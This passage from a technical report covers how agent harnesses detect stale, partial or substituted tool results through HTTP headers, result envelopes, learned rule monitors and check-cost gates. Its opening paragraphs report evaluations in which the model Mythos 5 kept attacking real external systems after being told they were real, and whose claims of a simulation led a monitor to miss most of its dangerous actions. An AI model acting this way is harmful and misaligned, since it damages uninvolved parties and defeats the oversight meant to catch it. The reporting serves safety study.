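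Just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, researchers added evidence that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replies in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. It gave up its original plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of attempts, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

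A reminder to contact only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but 40% of the time after the model had taken three more turns.

These results led Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to false beliefs about the environment. A LessWrong post, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, argued that a model's beliefs need more careful treatment when it uses motivated reasoning. By September, Anthropic agreed that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe, and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

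Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which uses another model to look for dangerous actions after they happen. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when it could not. A monitor that has to establish who answered should therefore use certificate and DNS checks rather than the agent's own account.

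Telling the model the facts plainly doesn't always correct its behaviour either. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic reviewed in October. According to AISI, Mythos 5 continued an attempted attack even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that exercise, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains, so an open connection was not itself a sign that something had gone wrong.

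Most of the evidence about the first three incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and helped run the exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported in July that Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, was conducting its own investigation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has also agreed to investigate. Anthropic has agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

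METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 has no report on these incidents, but the list may be incomplete, since it also omits METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

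## Response headers: age, completeness and type

Response headers describe the document a server sends, whereas a certificate identifies only the server. They include when the server produced the document, its length and its format. Almost every response has at least some of these headers, but few servers publish digests. Many agent tools discard the headers because most headers are meant for browsers and every line passed to the model uses tokens.

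### One response, line by line

Suppose a harness requests the retailer's product list from `https://shop.example/recalls.csv` at 15:00:00 GMT on 7 October 2026. Two seconds later it receives these headers, followed by the list:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Wed, 07 Oct 2026 09:00:00 GMT
Age: 21600
Cache-Control: max-age=86400
Cache-Status: edge; hit; ttl=64800
Last-Modified: Tue, 06 Oct 2026 18:30:00 GMT
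ETag: "v41"
Content-Type: text/csv
Content-Length: 582000
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `200 OK` | The request succeeded |
| `Date` | The retailer's server generated the response at 09:00 |
| `Age` | The server generated or last confirmed it about 21,600 seconds (six hours) ago |
| `Cache-Control` | A cache may reuse it for 86,400 seconds (24 hours) without checking |
| `Cache-Status` | A cache named "edge" had a stored copy, which it can reuse for another 64,800 seconds |
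| `Last-Modified` | This version of the list dates from 18:30 the evening before |
| `ETag` | The server's label for this version is "v41" |
| `Content-Type` | The data is a table of comma-separated values |
| `Content-Length` | The data is 582,000 bytes long |

The list has 9,700 rows of 60 bytes each, so it is complete. But the retailer published the current version at 10:00, so an agent that reads only the list reports 1,100 recalls instead of 1,200. The headers show that the copy can't include anything the retailer added after 09:00.

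RFC 9211, a 2022 internet standard, defines the `Cache-Status` header. Each cache on the path can add an entry, which helps an engineer find which cache served an old copy. Many services use their own header instead, such as Cloudflare's `CF-Cache-Status`.

### Calculating the age

The caching standard by Fielding and colleagues gives two independent ways to calculate a response's age. If some caches on the path may not report `Age` correctly, the client takes the larger result. Suppose the harness also stores the list and reuses it half an hour later:

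```
apparent age   = 15:00:02 − 09:00:00   = 21,602 s
corrected age  = 21,600 + 2            = 21,602 s
initial age    = max(21,602, 21,602)   = 21,602 s
current age    = 21,602 + 1,800        = 23,402 s
```

The apparent age is the arrival time minus `Date`. The corrected age is the `Age` header plus the two seconds the request took. The last line adds the half hour in the harness's own storage, giving an age of about six and a half hours. The permitted lifetime is 24 hours, so the copy counts as "fresh" for another 62,998 seconds, or about 17.5 hours, although it has been out of date since 10:00.

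The apparent age is wrong if the harness's and server's clocks disagree. The corrected age is wrong if a cache leaves out the `Age` header. In this example, the corrected age would then be two seconds, and only the apparent age would show that the copy is old. Nakamura (2024), in *[PATCH 1 of 2] Cache*, proposed adding the standard's age calculation to the cache of freenginx, an offshoot of the web server nginx, which suggests that the cache lacked it. A missing `Age` header therefore doesn't imply that the source server generated or confirmed the response for this request, although the presence of one implies that it did not.

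If the server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the last change. At 09:00 the list had been unchanged for 14.5 hours, so its estimated lifetime would be 87 minutes. If it had been unchanged for 20 days, the lifetime would be two days. A cache can therefore keep serving an outdated copy for longer when the list rarely changes.

A harness can set a stricter limit than the server's and reject, for example, any copy more than an hour old.

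### Asking whether a copy is current

A harness with a stored copy can ask the server whether it is still current by sending the copy's `ETag` in a conditional request:

```
GET /recalls.csv HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
If-None-Match: "v41"
```

If the list hasn't changed, the server replies with status 304 ("Not Modified") and no data, and the harness keeps its copy. Otherwise the server sends the new list with status 200 and a new `ETag`. Checking a large file this way uses little bandwidth when nothing has changed.

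In the example, however, the cache may answer before the request reaches the retailer. It also holds version 41, which counts as fresh, so it replies with 304. That reply shows only that the harness and the cache have the same old copy. The harness can add `Cache-Control: no-cache` to its request, which asks caches to check with the source first, but Fielding and colleagues note that a cache may ignore such directives from a client.

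Some servers send only `Last-Modified`. The harness can then check whether the file has changed since that time, but the header counts in whole seconds, so if the file changes twice within one second, the check can miss the later change. An `ETag` that begins with `W/` is weak, so it may stay the same after changes the server treats as unimportant.

The same label can protect an agent that reads a value and acts on it later. The agent sends its update with `If-Match: "v41"`, and a server that supports this carries out the update only if version 41 is still current. Otherwise it returns an explicit error, status 412. After a successful update, every cache on the request's path must discard or recheck its copy of that address. Other caches keep their copies, so another agent can still read the old value.

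### Caches that knowingly serve expired copies

A cache may sometimes serve a copy whose lifetime it knows has run out. RFC 5861, published in 2010, lets servers permit this with two directives:

```
Cache-Control: max-age=3600, stale-while-revalidate=600, stale-if-error=86400
```

| Age of the copy | What the cache may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | Serve the copy |
| 1 hour to 1 hour 10 minutes | Serve the expired copy and fetch a new one in the background |
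| Up to 25 hours | Serve the expired copy if the source server returns an error |
| Over 25 hours | Check with the source server before replying |

The background fetch saves visitors from waiting, but only the next visitor gets the new copy. Suppose an agent is the only visitor and checks the list every 65 minutes. Each time, it receives the 65-minute-old copy that the cache fetched after the previous visit.

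Serving old copies during an outage hides the failure from an agent, because its tool call succeeds even though the server is down. The practice makes sense for a news site, whose readers would rather see this morning's page than an error.

A cache that can't reach the source may serve an expired copy of any age, even without these directives. A server can forbid this with `must-revalidate`, which requires the cache to return an error, normally status 504, if it can't confirm an expired copy. Fielding and colleagues reserve this directive for data whose unchecked use could cause incorrect operation, for example by making a financial transaction silently fail to happen. A recall list would be a reasonable candidate too.

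The 2022 caching standard dropped the `Warning` header, which could mark expired copies, so a harness has to detect them itself by comparing a copy's age with its permitted lifetime.

### Signs of missing data

How a client can detect an interrupted transfer depends on how the server marks the end of the data:

| How the data ends | Sign of an interrupted transfer |
|---|---|
| After the number of bytes in `Content-Length` | Fewer bytes arrive |
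| With a chunk of size zero | The final chunk is missing |
| When an encrypted connection closes | The TLS closing message is missing |
| When an unencrypted connection closes | None, unless the connection reports an error |

In a chunked transfer, the server puts the size of each chunk before it, as a hexadecimal number. Here it sends the text `{"recalls":1200}` in chunks of 11 bytes ("b") and 5 bytes:

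```
b
{"recalls":
5
1200}
0
```

If the connection breaks just before the zero-length chunk that ends a chunked JSON response, all the text has arrived and is valid JSON. The client must still record the response as incomplete, because another chunk could have followed.

Under the IETF standard for HTTP/1.1, a response over an encrypted connection with neither a length nor a final chunk to mark its end is complete only if the connection's closing message arrived. The client can ignore a missing closing message if the response has a length or a final chunk. The newer HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 mark the end of every response with a separate signal.

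A client can also ask for part of a file, for example to resume a download. The server then replies with status 206 and states which part it sent:

```
HTTP/1.1 206 Partial Content
Content-Range: bytes 0-59999/582000
Content-Length: 60000
```

The response contains only the first 60,000 of 582,000 bytes, or 1,000 rows. `Content-Length` gives the length of this part only, so a length check passes. A program that treats every status code from 200 to 299 as success will accept the part as the whole list unless it reads `Content-Range`.

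Services that send long lists in pages sometimes put the address of the next page in a header:

```
Link: <https://shop.example/recalls?page=2>; rel="next"
```

GitHub's REST API puts the link to the next page in the `Link` response header, and the response body is often a plain list with no sign that more pages exist. If the harness passes on only the body, the agent can't know that it should ask for the next page.

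### Software that accepts a short response

These signs help only if the client checks them. Many Python programs fetch web pages with the requests library, which relies on urllib3. urllib3 has compared the amount of data received with `Content-Length` by default only since version 2.0, released in 2023, and an agent's environment may still contain an older version. In that case, if a server announces 582,000 bytes and the connection closes after 60,000, requests can return the first 1,000 rows with status 200 and no error.

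A harness that adds its own length check has to count the bytes as they arrive, before decompression. Servers often compress text, and `Content-Length` then gives the compressed size, not the length of the text the program reads.

The command-line program curl is stricter and reports an error when a transfer ends early. Stenberg, who created curl, recalled that this made him confident he could make Firefox equally strict in 2014, before faulty websites defeated the attempt. But an agent can easily hide curl's error:

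```
curl -s https://shop.example/recalls.csv | grep -c recalled
```

The option `-s` suppresses the error message. In most shells, a pipeline also reports only whether its last command succeeded, in this case the `grep` that counts matching rows. If the transfer breaks off after 1,000 rows, the agent sees the number 45 and a successful command. Using `-sS` keeps the error message, and `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails.

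Programmers can also switch off the check for the TLS closing message. The standard library of the programming language Zig has a setting for this called `allow_truncation_attacks`. Enabling it is safe only if the program checks the amount of data in some other way.

The HTTP/1.1 standard gives the example of a browser that displays medical histories or drug interactions, which needs to tell the user when the protocol shows that the information is incomplete or expired. An agent that answers questions about drug interactions should do the same, but it can't if its harness discards the evidence.

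### A login page instead of a data file

Headers can also show that a server has sent a different document. Suppose the product list requires a login and the harness's session has expired. The server answers with a redirect:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://shop.example/login?next=/recalls.csv
```

The harness follows it automatically and receives the login page. Comparing the final response with what the harness expected makes the substitution obvious:

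| | Product list | Login page |
|---|---|---|
| Final status | 200 | 200 |
| Final address | `/recalls.csv` | `/login?next=/recalls.csv` |
| `Content-Type` | `text/csv` | `text/html` |
| `Content-Length` | 582,000 | 4,100 |

Checking the final address won't catch a login form that the server sends directly from the list's address, without a redirect. Checking `Content-Type` will, unless the agent asked for an ordinary web page, since the login form is one too. Neither check catches a test server that sends its own list from the same address with the same type.

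Both checks need some tolerance. Many redirects are harmless, such as one from "http" to "https" or from "shop.example" to "www.shop.example". Some servers label data files as plain text or unspecified binary data. A harness that accepts only `text/csv` would reject many good files, so rejecting HTML where the agent expected data is more practical.

Caches can cause substitution as well. If a site uses a request header to decide which version of a page to send, it should name that header in a `Vary` response header, for example `Vary: User-Agent`. If it doesn't, a cache may store the version for one kind of visitor and serve it to everyone, so an agent could receive a page meant for phones, or a person could receive one meant for agents.

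### What agent fetch tools pass on

The model usually receives only a few of these details:

- Anthropic's web fetch tool returns only the address, the content and the retrieval time. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese version of the tool's documentation, lists no result field for the response headers or for whether the tool cut the text.
- Google's Gemini models read web pages with a tool that looks in Google's search index first and fetches the live page only if the index doesn't have it. Google Cloud's *URL context* shows a response that contains the retrieved address and a status for each page, but neither the age of the indexed copy nor any headers.
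- Claude Code has a separate tool called WebFetch. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an outside analysis, found that it caches pages for 15 minutes and cuts the text at 100 KB with a warning. This may have changed since.

According to its documentation, the Google tool provides "live versions of web pages", but some information may be stale. The warning about stale information is more useful, because the index usually still has the old version of a page that changed an hour ago. The documentation describes no setting that skips the index.

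Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify whether a cached page's retrieval time is the time of the original download or the latest call. If it is the time of the latest call, an old copy would carry a current timestamp.

Providers also choose different caching defaults. A cache was the likely but unproven cause of the outdated Slack limits. Classmethod reports that ChatGPT found the right figures when it took over the research from Claude. The writer notes that OpenAI's search tool fetches live pages by default, and that Claude's chat website seemed to offer no way to bypass the cache.

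WebFetch handles redirects more carefully than many tools. It follows redirects within a site, but when one leads to another site, it reports the new address and lets the model decide whether to fetch it. This would reveal a redirect from a company page to an outside login service, but not a login page on the site itself. Engineering Playbook's *WebFetch and WebSearch*, an anonymous guide, warns that the tool returns the login page for any page that requires a login.

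Errors can also look like successes to the software around the agent. When a fetch fails, Anthropic's API still returns status 200 and puts an error code in the response body. Claude receives the error and can react to it, but a monitoring program that checks only status codes will record a success.

An agent that can run commands can collect the headers itself:

```
curl -sSL -D headers.txt -o recalls.csv \
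  -w '%{url_effective}\n' https://shop.example/recalls.csv
```

This command saves the list and the headers, including those of any redirects, in separate files and prints the final address. The site may respond differently to curl than to the agent's usual tool, so the headers describe only this download.

### Faults that leave no trace in the headers

| What the agent receives | Do the headers expose the fault? |
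|---|---|
| An old copy from a cache | Usually, through `Age` or `Date` |
| A new response built from an old database copy | No |
| The first 1,000 rows, because the transfer to the harness broke off | Yes, if the server marked the end and the client checks |
| The first 1,000 rows, because a proxy received only those | Usually not |
| The first 1,000 rows, because the harness cut the rest | No |
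| A login page | Usually, through the final address or `Content-Type` |
| A test server's list | Usually not |

A server may generate a new response from a database copy that stopped updating on Tuesday. `Date` then gives the current time, and there is no `Age` header because no cache was involved. `Last-Modified` is just as misleading if a nightly job rewrites the file from the same old copy, because it shows last night's date although none of the rows have changed.

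Proxies and other intermediaries can change headers. A company's proxy may remove `ETag`, and a delivery network may replace the retailer's caching rules with its own. Chunking applies only to a single connection, so any intermediary may undo it and forward the data in another form. If a faulty proxy accepts a transfer that broke off after 60,000 bytes and forwards it with `Content-Length: 60000`, the harness receives a response that passes every length check. A digest from the retailer's server could still reveal the missing data.

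Pages that a program generates for each request often have no `ETag` or `Last-Modified` header, so the harness has nothing to put in a conditional request. Headers also describe the data only as it arrived, so they don't show whether the harness truncated it afterwards. A harness can confirm that it received 582,000 bytes and then pass the model only the first 60,000.

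## Checks on tool results inside the harness

Only the harness handles both a tool's result and the text the model receives, so only it can compare them. If it receives 10,000 rows of the retailer's product list and passes on 1,000, it can count both and report the difference. Sehgal and colleagues recommend recording, for every tool call, which main fields of the result reached the model and whether the delivered text is still valid.

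Checking the agent's answer afterwards is a poor substitute for checking tool results in the harness. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. One of its search tools fetched at most 20 documents and then reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers that relied on such omissions and gave them to three verifier models together with the tool's text. The verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 checks, but rejected them in all 90 when the text included the missing facts.

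### A result envelope

The harness can supply such facts in an envelope, a set of fields that it adds around the data. For the product list, the envelope could look like this:

```
{
  "source": "https://shop.example/recalls.csv",
  "server": "203.0.113.20",
  "generated_at": "2026-10-07T15:00:01Z",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-10-07T15:00:02Z",
  "total_rows": 10000,
  "rows_here": 1000,
  "complete": false,
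  "next_row": 1001,
  "data": [ ... ]
}
```

The last field before the data is a cursor, which marks where the remaining rows begin. An agent that finds 45 recalls in these rows can answer "at least 45", or request the rest and count the recalls in all 1,200.

The total must come from the source or from the harness's own full copy. The archive's search tool counted only the documents it had fetched, so its total was always the size of the excerpt. If neither the source nor the harness knows the total, the envelope should say "unknown". The next table shows the fields when the harness passes on every row it received, and the truncated transfer had no stated length:

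| Field | Current list | Old copy | First 1,000 rows | Test server's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 203.0.113.20 | 203.0.113.20 | 203.0.113.20 | 10.0.4.7 |
| Generated at | 15:00 | 09:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Total rows | 10,000 | 9,700 | Unknown | 10,000 |
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

Each fault changes at least one field, but the agent can detect the change only if it has an expected value or source to compare the field with. For example, the address 10.0.4.7 is suspicious only if the list should come from a public server.

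Several research systems already use parts of this design:

- The database tool in *ReToolSQL* (2026) returns a row count and a truncation flag with the rows.
- *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) replaces an oversized response with valid JSON that contains the beginning and end of the text, its original length and a truncation marker.
- *Unsatz* (2026) archives responses longer than 20,000 characters and lets the agent read them in pieces, each with its position, the total length and the start of the next piece.

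Everyday tools are less consistent. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model examined the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that did not come from benchmarks, about two in five of those that limit their results gave no sign that more records existed. One tool for the payment company Stripe dropped a "has more" flag that Stripe's API provides. The paper also notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field for marking a tool result as partial.

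### Whether agents use the extra information

Jeffries tested the effect on agents by giving three models the same tool results with two different wordings. The original wording left out a key fact, and the repaired wording stated it. The table shows how often the agents then made a claim that the evidence didn't support, with 120 answers per cell:

| Missing fact | Original wording | Repaired wording |
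|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list left out further matches | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The repaired wording often also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the improvement can't be credited to the facts alone. Labels barely helped with the confusing identifiers. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction between them, for example by rejecting a document number where a tool expects a scan number.

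Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents act on such information. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two reservations match. The agent should find out which one the user means before it cancels anything. The researchers varied what the search returned and measured how often the agent acted anyway:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
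|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When a result included a total or a note, the newest models used it well, whereas many earlier agents read the total and still cancelled the reservation they could see. When the result gave no sign of a second match, the newest models were no more careful than the earlier ones. Improving the model therefore makes an envelope more useful, but can't make up for leaving it out.

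### Learning rules from clean runs

An envelope describes how the data arrived. Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah, instead checks whether the values themselves follow rules learned from earlier results. It works in four steps:

1. The software collects tool results from runs without faults. For ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues in which agents rarely recovered from silent faults, it used 400 such runs.
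2. It looks for regularities and keeps a rule only if it held in every example and there were enough examples. This produced 15,041 rules in under two seconds without any calls to a model.
3. During a new task, it tests each tool result against the rules for that tool.
4. If a result breaks a rule, the software keeps the result and attaches a warning. The warning names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover, usually including the original one.

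The rules are simple:

| Rule | Condition for keeping it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | The field appears in every example | Every product has a price |
| Positive number | At least three examples, all above zero | Prices are positive |
| Known category | At least four examples with no more than eight different values | The status is "recalled" or "on sale" |
| Repeated input | At least two examples, always identical to the request | The response has the product number the agent asked for |
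| Fixed relation | At least four examples that fit one linear formula | The total is the subtotal plus a fixed delivery fee |

Suppose a product tool returns a price of −20. The agent would receive that result with a warning like this:

```
{
  "status": "inconsistent",
  "violation": {"property": "nonpositive_value", "path": "price"},
  "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_product", "search_catalogue"]
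}
```

The agent can retry, switch tools or ignore the warning.

### How well Outcome Monitors worked

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The rules for each task came only from other tasks. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without warnings and 90 (28.1%) with them. The warnings turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures, and 230 runs failed even with them.

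In a separate audit, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. How many alarms are real also depends on how common faults are. If 1% of tool results are faulty, the share of alarms that are real is

0.01 × 0.796 / (0.01 × 0.796 + 0.99 × 0.0139) = 37%

If 10% are faulty, the share is 86%.

The list of recovery tools accounted for the measurable benefit. In another experiment, the researchers attached a general warning to every tool result, with or without the list:

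| What the agent received | Completed runs |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 of 114 |
| Warning without recovery tools | 30 of 114 |
| Warning with recovery tools | 43 of 114 |

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning alone. No tool description in ToolMaze named a substitute, so the list also gave the agent information it could not get elsewhere. Part of the gain may therefore come from better tool documentation rather than from detecting faults.

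Results elsewhere were mixed. In τ-bench, a simulated shop where agents handle customer requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks with warnings and 6 without them when the fault was an unknown order status. When the fault was a payment that didn't match the order total, it completed 35 with or without warnings. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks either way. The monitor raised an alarm in every faulty run, but the agents finished most of those tasks despite the fault, so there were few failures for the warnings to prevent.

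### Faults that break no rule

Most of the faults in these tests were of kinds the rules could express. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used eight fault types derived from Wu's taxonomy of silent failures, written by someone who had not seen the rules. Detection fell to about 46%. The results for six of the types with DeepSeek V4 Flash were:

| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Empty result from a step that never really ran | 10 of 10 |
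| Values shifted into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 |
| Outdated status | 7 of 10 |
| Error page in place of data | 3 of 10 |
| Swapped reference number | 1 of 9 |
| Truncated content | 0 of 8 |

The rules caught 83% of faults that affected structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. A rule can't distinguish a correct result from a wrong one if it accepts both. For example, a format rule accepts a correctly formatted reference number even if it belongs to another order.

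Old data passes for a similar reason. A rule that held for every correct version of the product list also held for Monday's version, so Monday's list will still pass on Friday. The cases of outdated status that were detected probably broke some other rule, for example by containing a value that had never appeared in that field.

The table applies four rules to the recall list:

| Rule | Old copy | First 1,000 rows | Test server's list |
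|---|---|---|---|
| Every row has a product number, price and status | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every price is positive | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every status is a known one | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The stated number of recalls matches the marked rows | Passes | Fails if the stated number covers the full list | Passes |

The harness could add a rule that the number of recalls never falls. If the harness had already recorded 1,200 recalls, the rule would flag all three lists, which have 1,100, 45 and 300. But it would also flag a correct list after the retailer withdraws a recall, and would accept a wrong list with 1,250. To catch a wrong value that is plausible in every respect, the harness must compare the result with something outside it, such as a digest, a second source or a fresh read.

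### Refreshing and replanning

A fresh read can also do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with the model Qwen3-14B. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness left the agent's observation unchanged, replaced it with one from one or two actions earlier, or replaced it with a message that it was unavailable.

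The researchers then continued each run twice from the same point, once with an intervention and once without. The intervention had rescued the task if only the run with it succeeded, and had done harm if only the run without it succeeded.

They compared three interventions. A refresh looked at the surroundings again and showed the agent the new observation. A second version looked again but hid the result. The third asked the agent to replan using what it already knew. The table shows rescues minus harms in 67 tasks:

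| Intervention | Correct observation, immediate intervention | Observation two steps old, intervention after four more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −6 | +9 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −4 | +7 |
| Replanning | −10 | +1 |

All three did harm when nothing was wrong, and replanning did the most harm. When the observation was stale, refreshing helped and replanning made almost no difference. The two columns differ in timing as well as in the fault, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of staleness.

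The refresh rescued ten tasks, and the version with the hidden result rescued eight of those ten, so most rescues did not need the new observation. One possible reason is that the agent had already received newer observations during the four actions since the fault, and the extra step only changed what it did next.

Refreshing a stale observation also sometimes did harm. In a larger group of 106 tasks, refreshing rescued 17 and harmed 10 when observations were stale, and rescued 2 and harmed 6 when they were correct. In a separate group of 100 tasks, the average effect was +4 percentage points with stale observations, which could be due to chance, and zero with correct ones.

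Xiao and colleagues then built a policy that decides when to refresh. It estimates the chance that the observation is faulty and the chances of success with and without a refresh. It intervenes only if a fault is likely, failure is sufficiently likely and the expected benefit outweighs the risk of harm. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions:

| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with the policy | Rescued | Harmed |
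|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 | 0 |
| One step old | 68.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps old | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9 | 2 |
| Unavailable | 72.0% | 73.3% | 1 | 0 |

Overall, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler policy that refreshed whenever an observation looked suspicious reached 72.3% with about as many refreshes. The difference between the two policies could be due to chance. Agents did worse with an observation two steps old than with none, which fits the pattern of silent failures doing more damage than explicit ones.

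### Warning the agent or blocking the action

When a check fails, the harness can warn the agent or block its next action until it rereads the data. A warning lets a correct run continue, but the agent may ignore the warning. Blocking makes the failure explicit, but a false alarm then stops correct work.

False alarms add up over a long task. At a false-positive rate of 1.39% per tool result, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten correct results is 1 − 0.9861^10, or about 13%, if errors are independent. A monitor that blocked on every alarm would needlessly interrupt about one in eight such runs.

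Even warnings can disturb correct runs. Outcome Monitors raised false alarms in 14 of 114 runs without faults. When the same tasks were run with and without the monitor, 5 succeeded only with it and 5 only without it. Using the least favourable estimates within their margins of error, Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that the warnings help overall only if faults affect at least about 32% of tasks. On their central estimates, the warnings do no net harm at any fault rate.

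Blocking works better when the harness or the tool can test an exact condition. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 τ-bench tasks. The original lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 25.8% of conversations and completed only 11.8% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues then made the tool withhold the account until the agent supplied a matching street address. An agent could then no longer change the wrong account as long as the user gave the right street. Task completion was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

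This check works only if the user knows the street and answers truthfully. It doesn't prove identity, because anyone who knows a customer's street can pass it. Still, it shows that a block doesn't have to reduce completion if the agent can easily get what the tool requires.

### The cost of a check and the cost of an error

Whether to check again depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use it for printed documents without asking but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

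Suppose that chance is 5%. Confirming the address costs £0.10 and gives the right result 90% of the time, and passing the order to a member of staff costs £2. If the agent ships without checking, the expected cost is 5% of the cost of a wrong delivery. If it checks first, it then takes whichever option is cheaper given the result:

| Cost of a wrong delivery | Ship without checking | Check first | Pass to staff | Cheapest choice |
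|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £0.25 | £0.35 | £2.00 | Ship |
| £50 | £2.50 | £0.63 | £2.00 | Check |
| £1,000 | £50.00 | £2.10 | £2.00 | Pass to staff |

In the second row, the check confirms the address 86% of the time, and the agent ships the order. Otherwise, the agent passes the order to staff. The expected cost is the sum of the check (£0.10), staff time (14% of £2, or £0.28) and shipping to bad addresses that the check wrongly confirmed (0.5% of £50, or £0.25).

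In the other two rows, the check adds £0.10 without changing the agent's decision. When a wrong address costs £5, the agent would ship even if the check suggested that the address was wrong. At £1,000, a confirmed address would still have a 0.6% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of £5.81, so the agent would pass the order on anyway. A check is worth paying for only if its result can change the decision, which with these figures happens when a wrong address costs between about £8 and £324.

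Wang and colleagues built a gate that applies this reasoning before an agent changes anything. It identifies the stored facts an action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong and chooses checks by their expected value. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, where many of the stored facts had gone out of date:

| Policy | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action ran |
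|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Static policy with the same information | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| Checks chosen step by step | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Checking everything still let harmful actions through, probably because some checks gave wrong results and some facts could not be checked. The zeros count only errors the gate was responsible for. When mistakes in the agent's own planning are included, 7.0% of runs with the gate caused harm.

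In AppWorld, a simplified version of the gate reduced cases with harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9%, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. This trade-off may be acceptable for payments or deletions, but not for drafting a note that the user will read first.

The gate depends on estimates that a harness may not have. It can't check a fact it failed to identify as relevant, and someone has to estimate the harm an error would cause when the software doesn't measure it. If the retailer sets the estimate for a missed recall too low, the gate will let the agent use the old list without rereading it.
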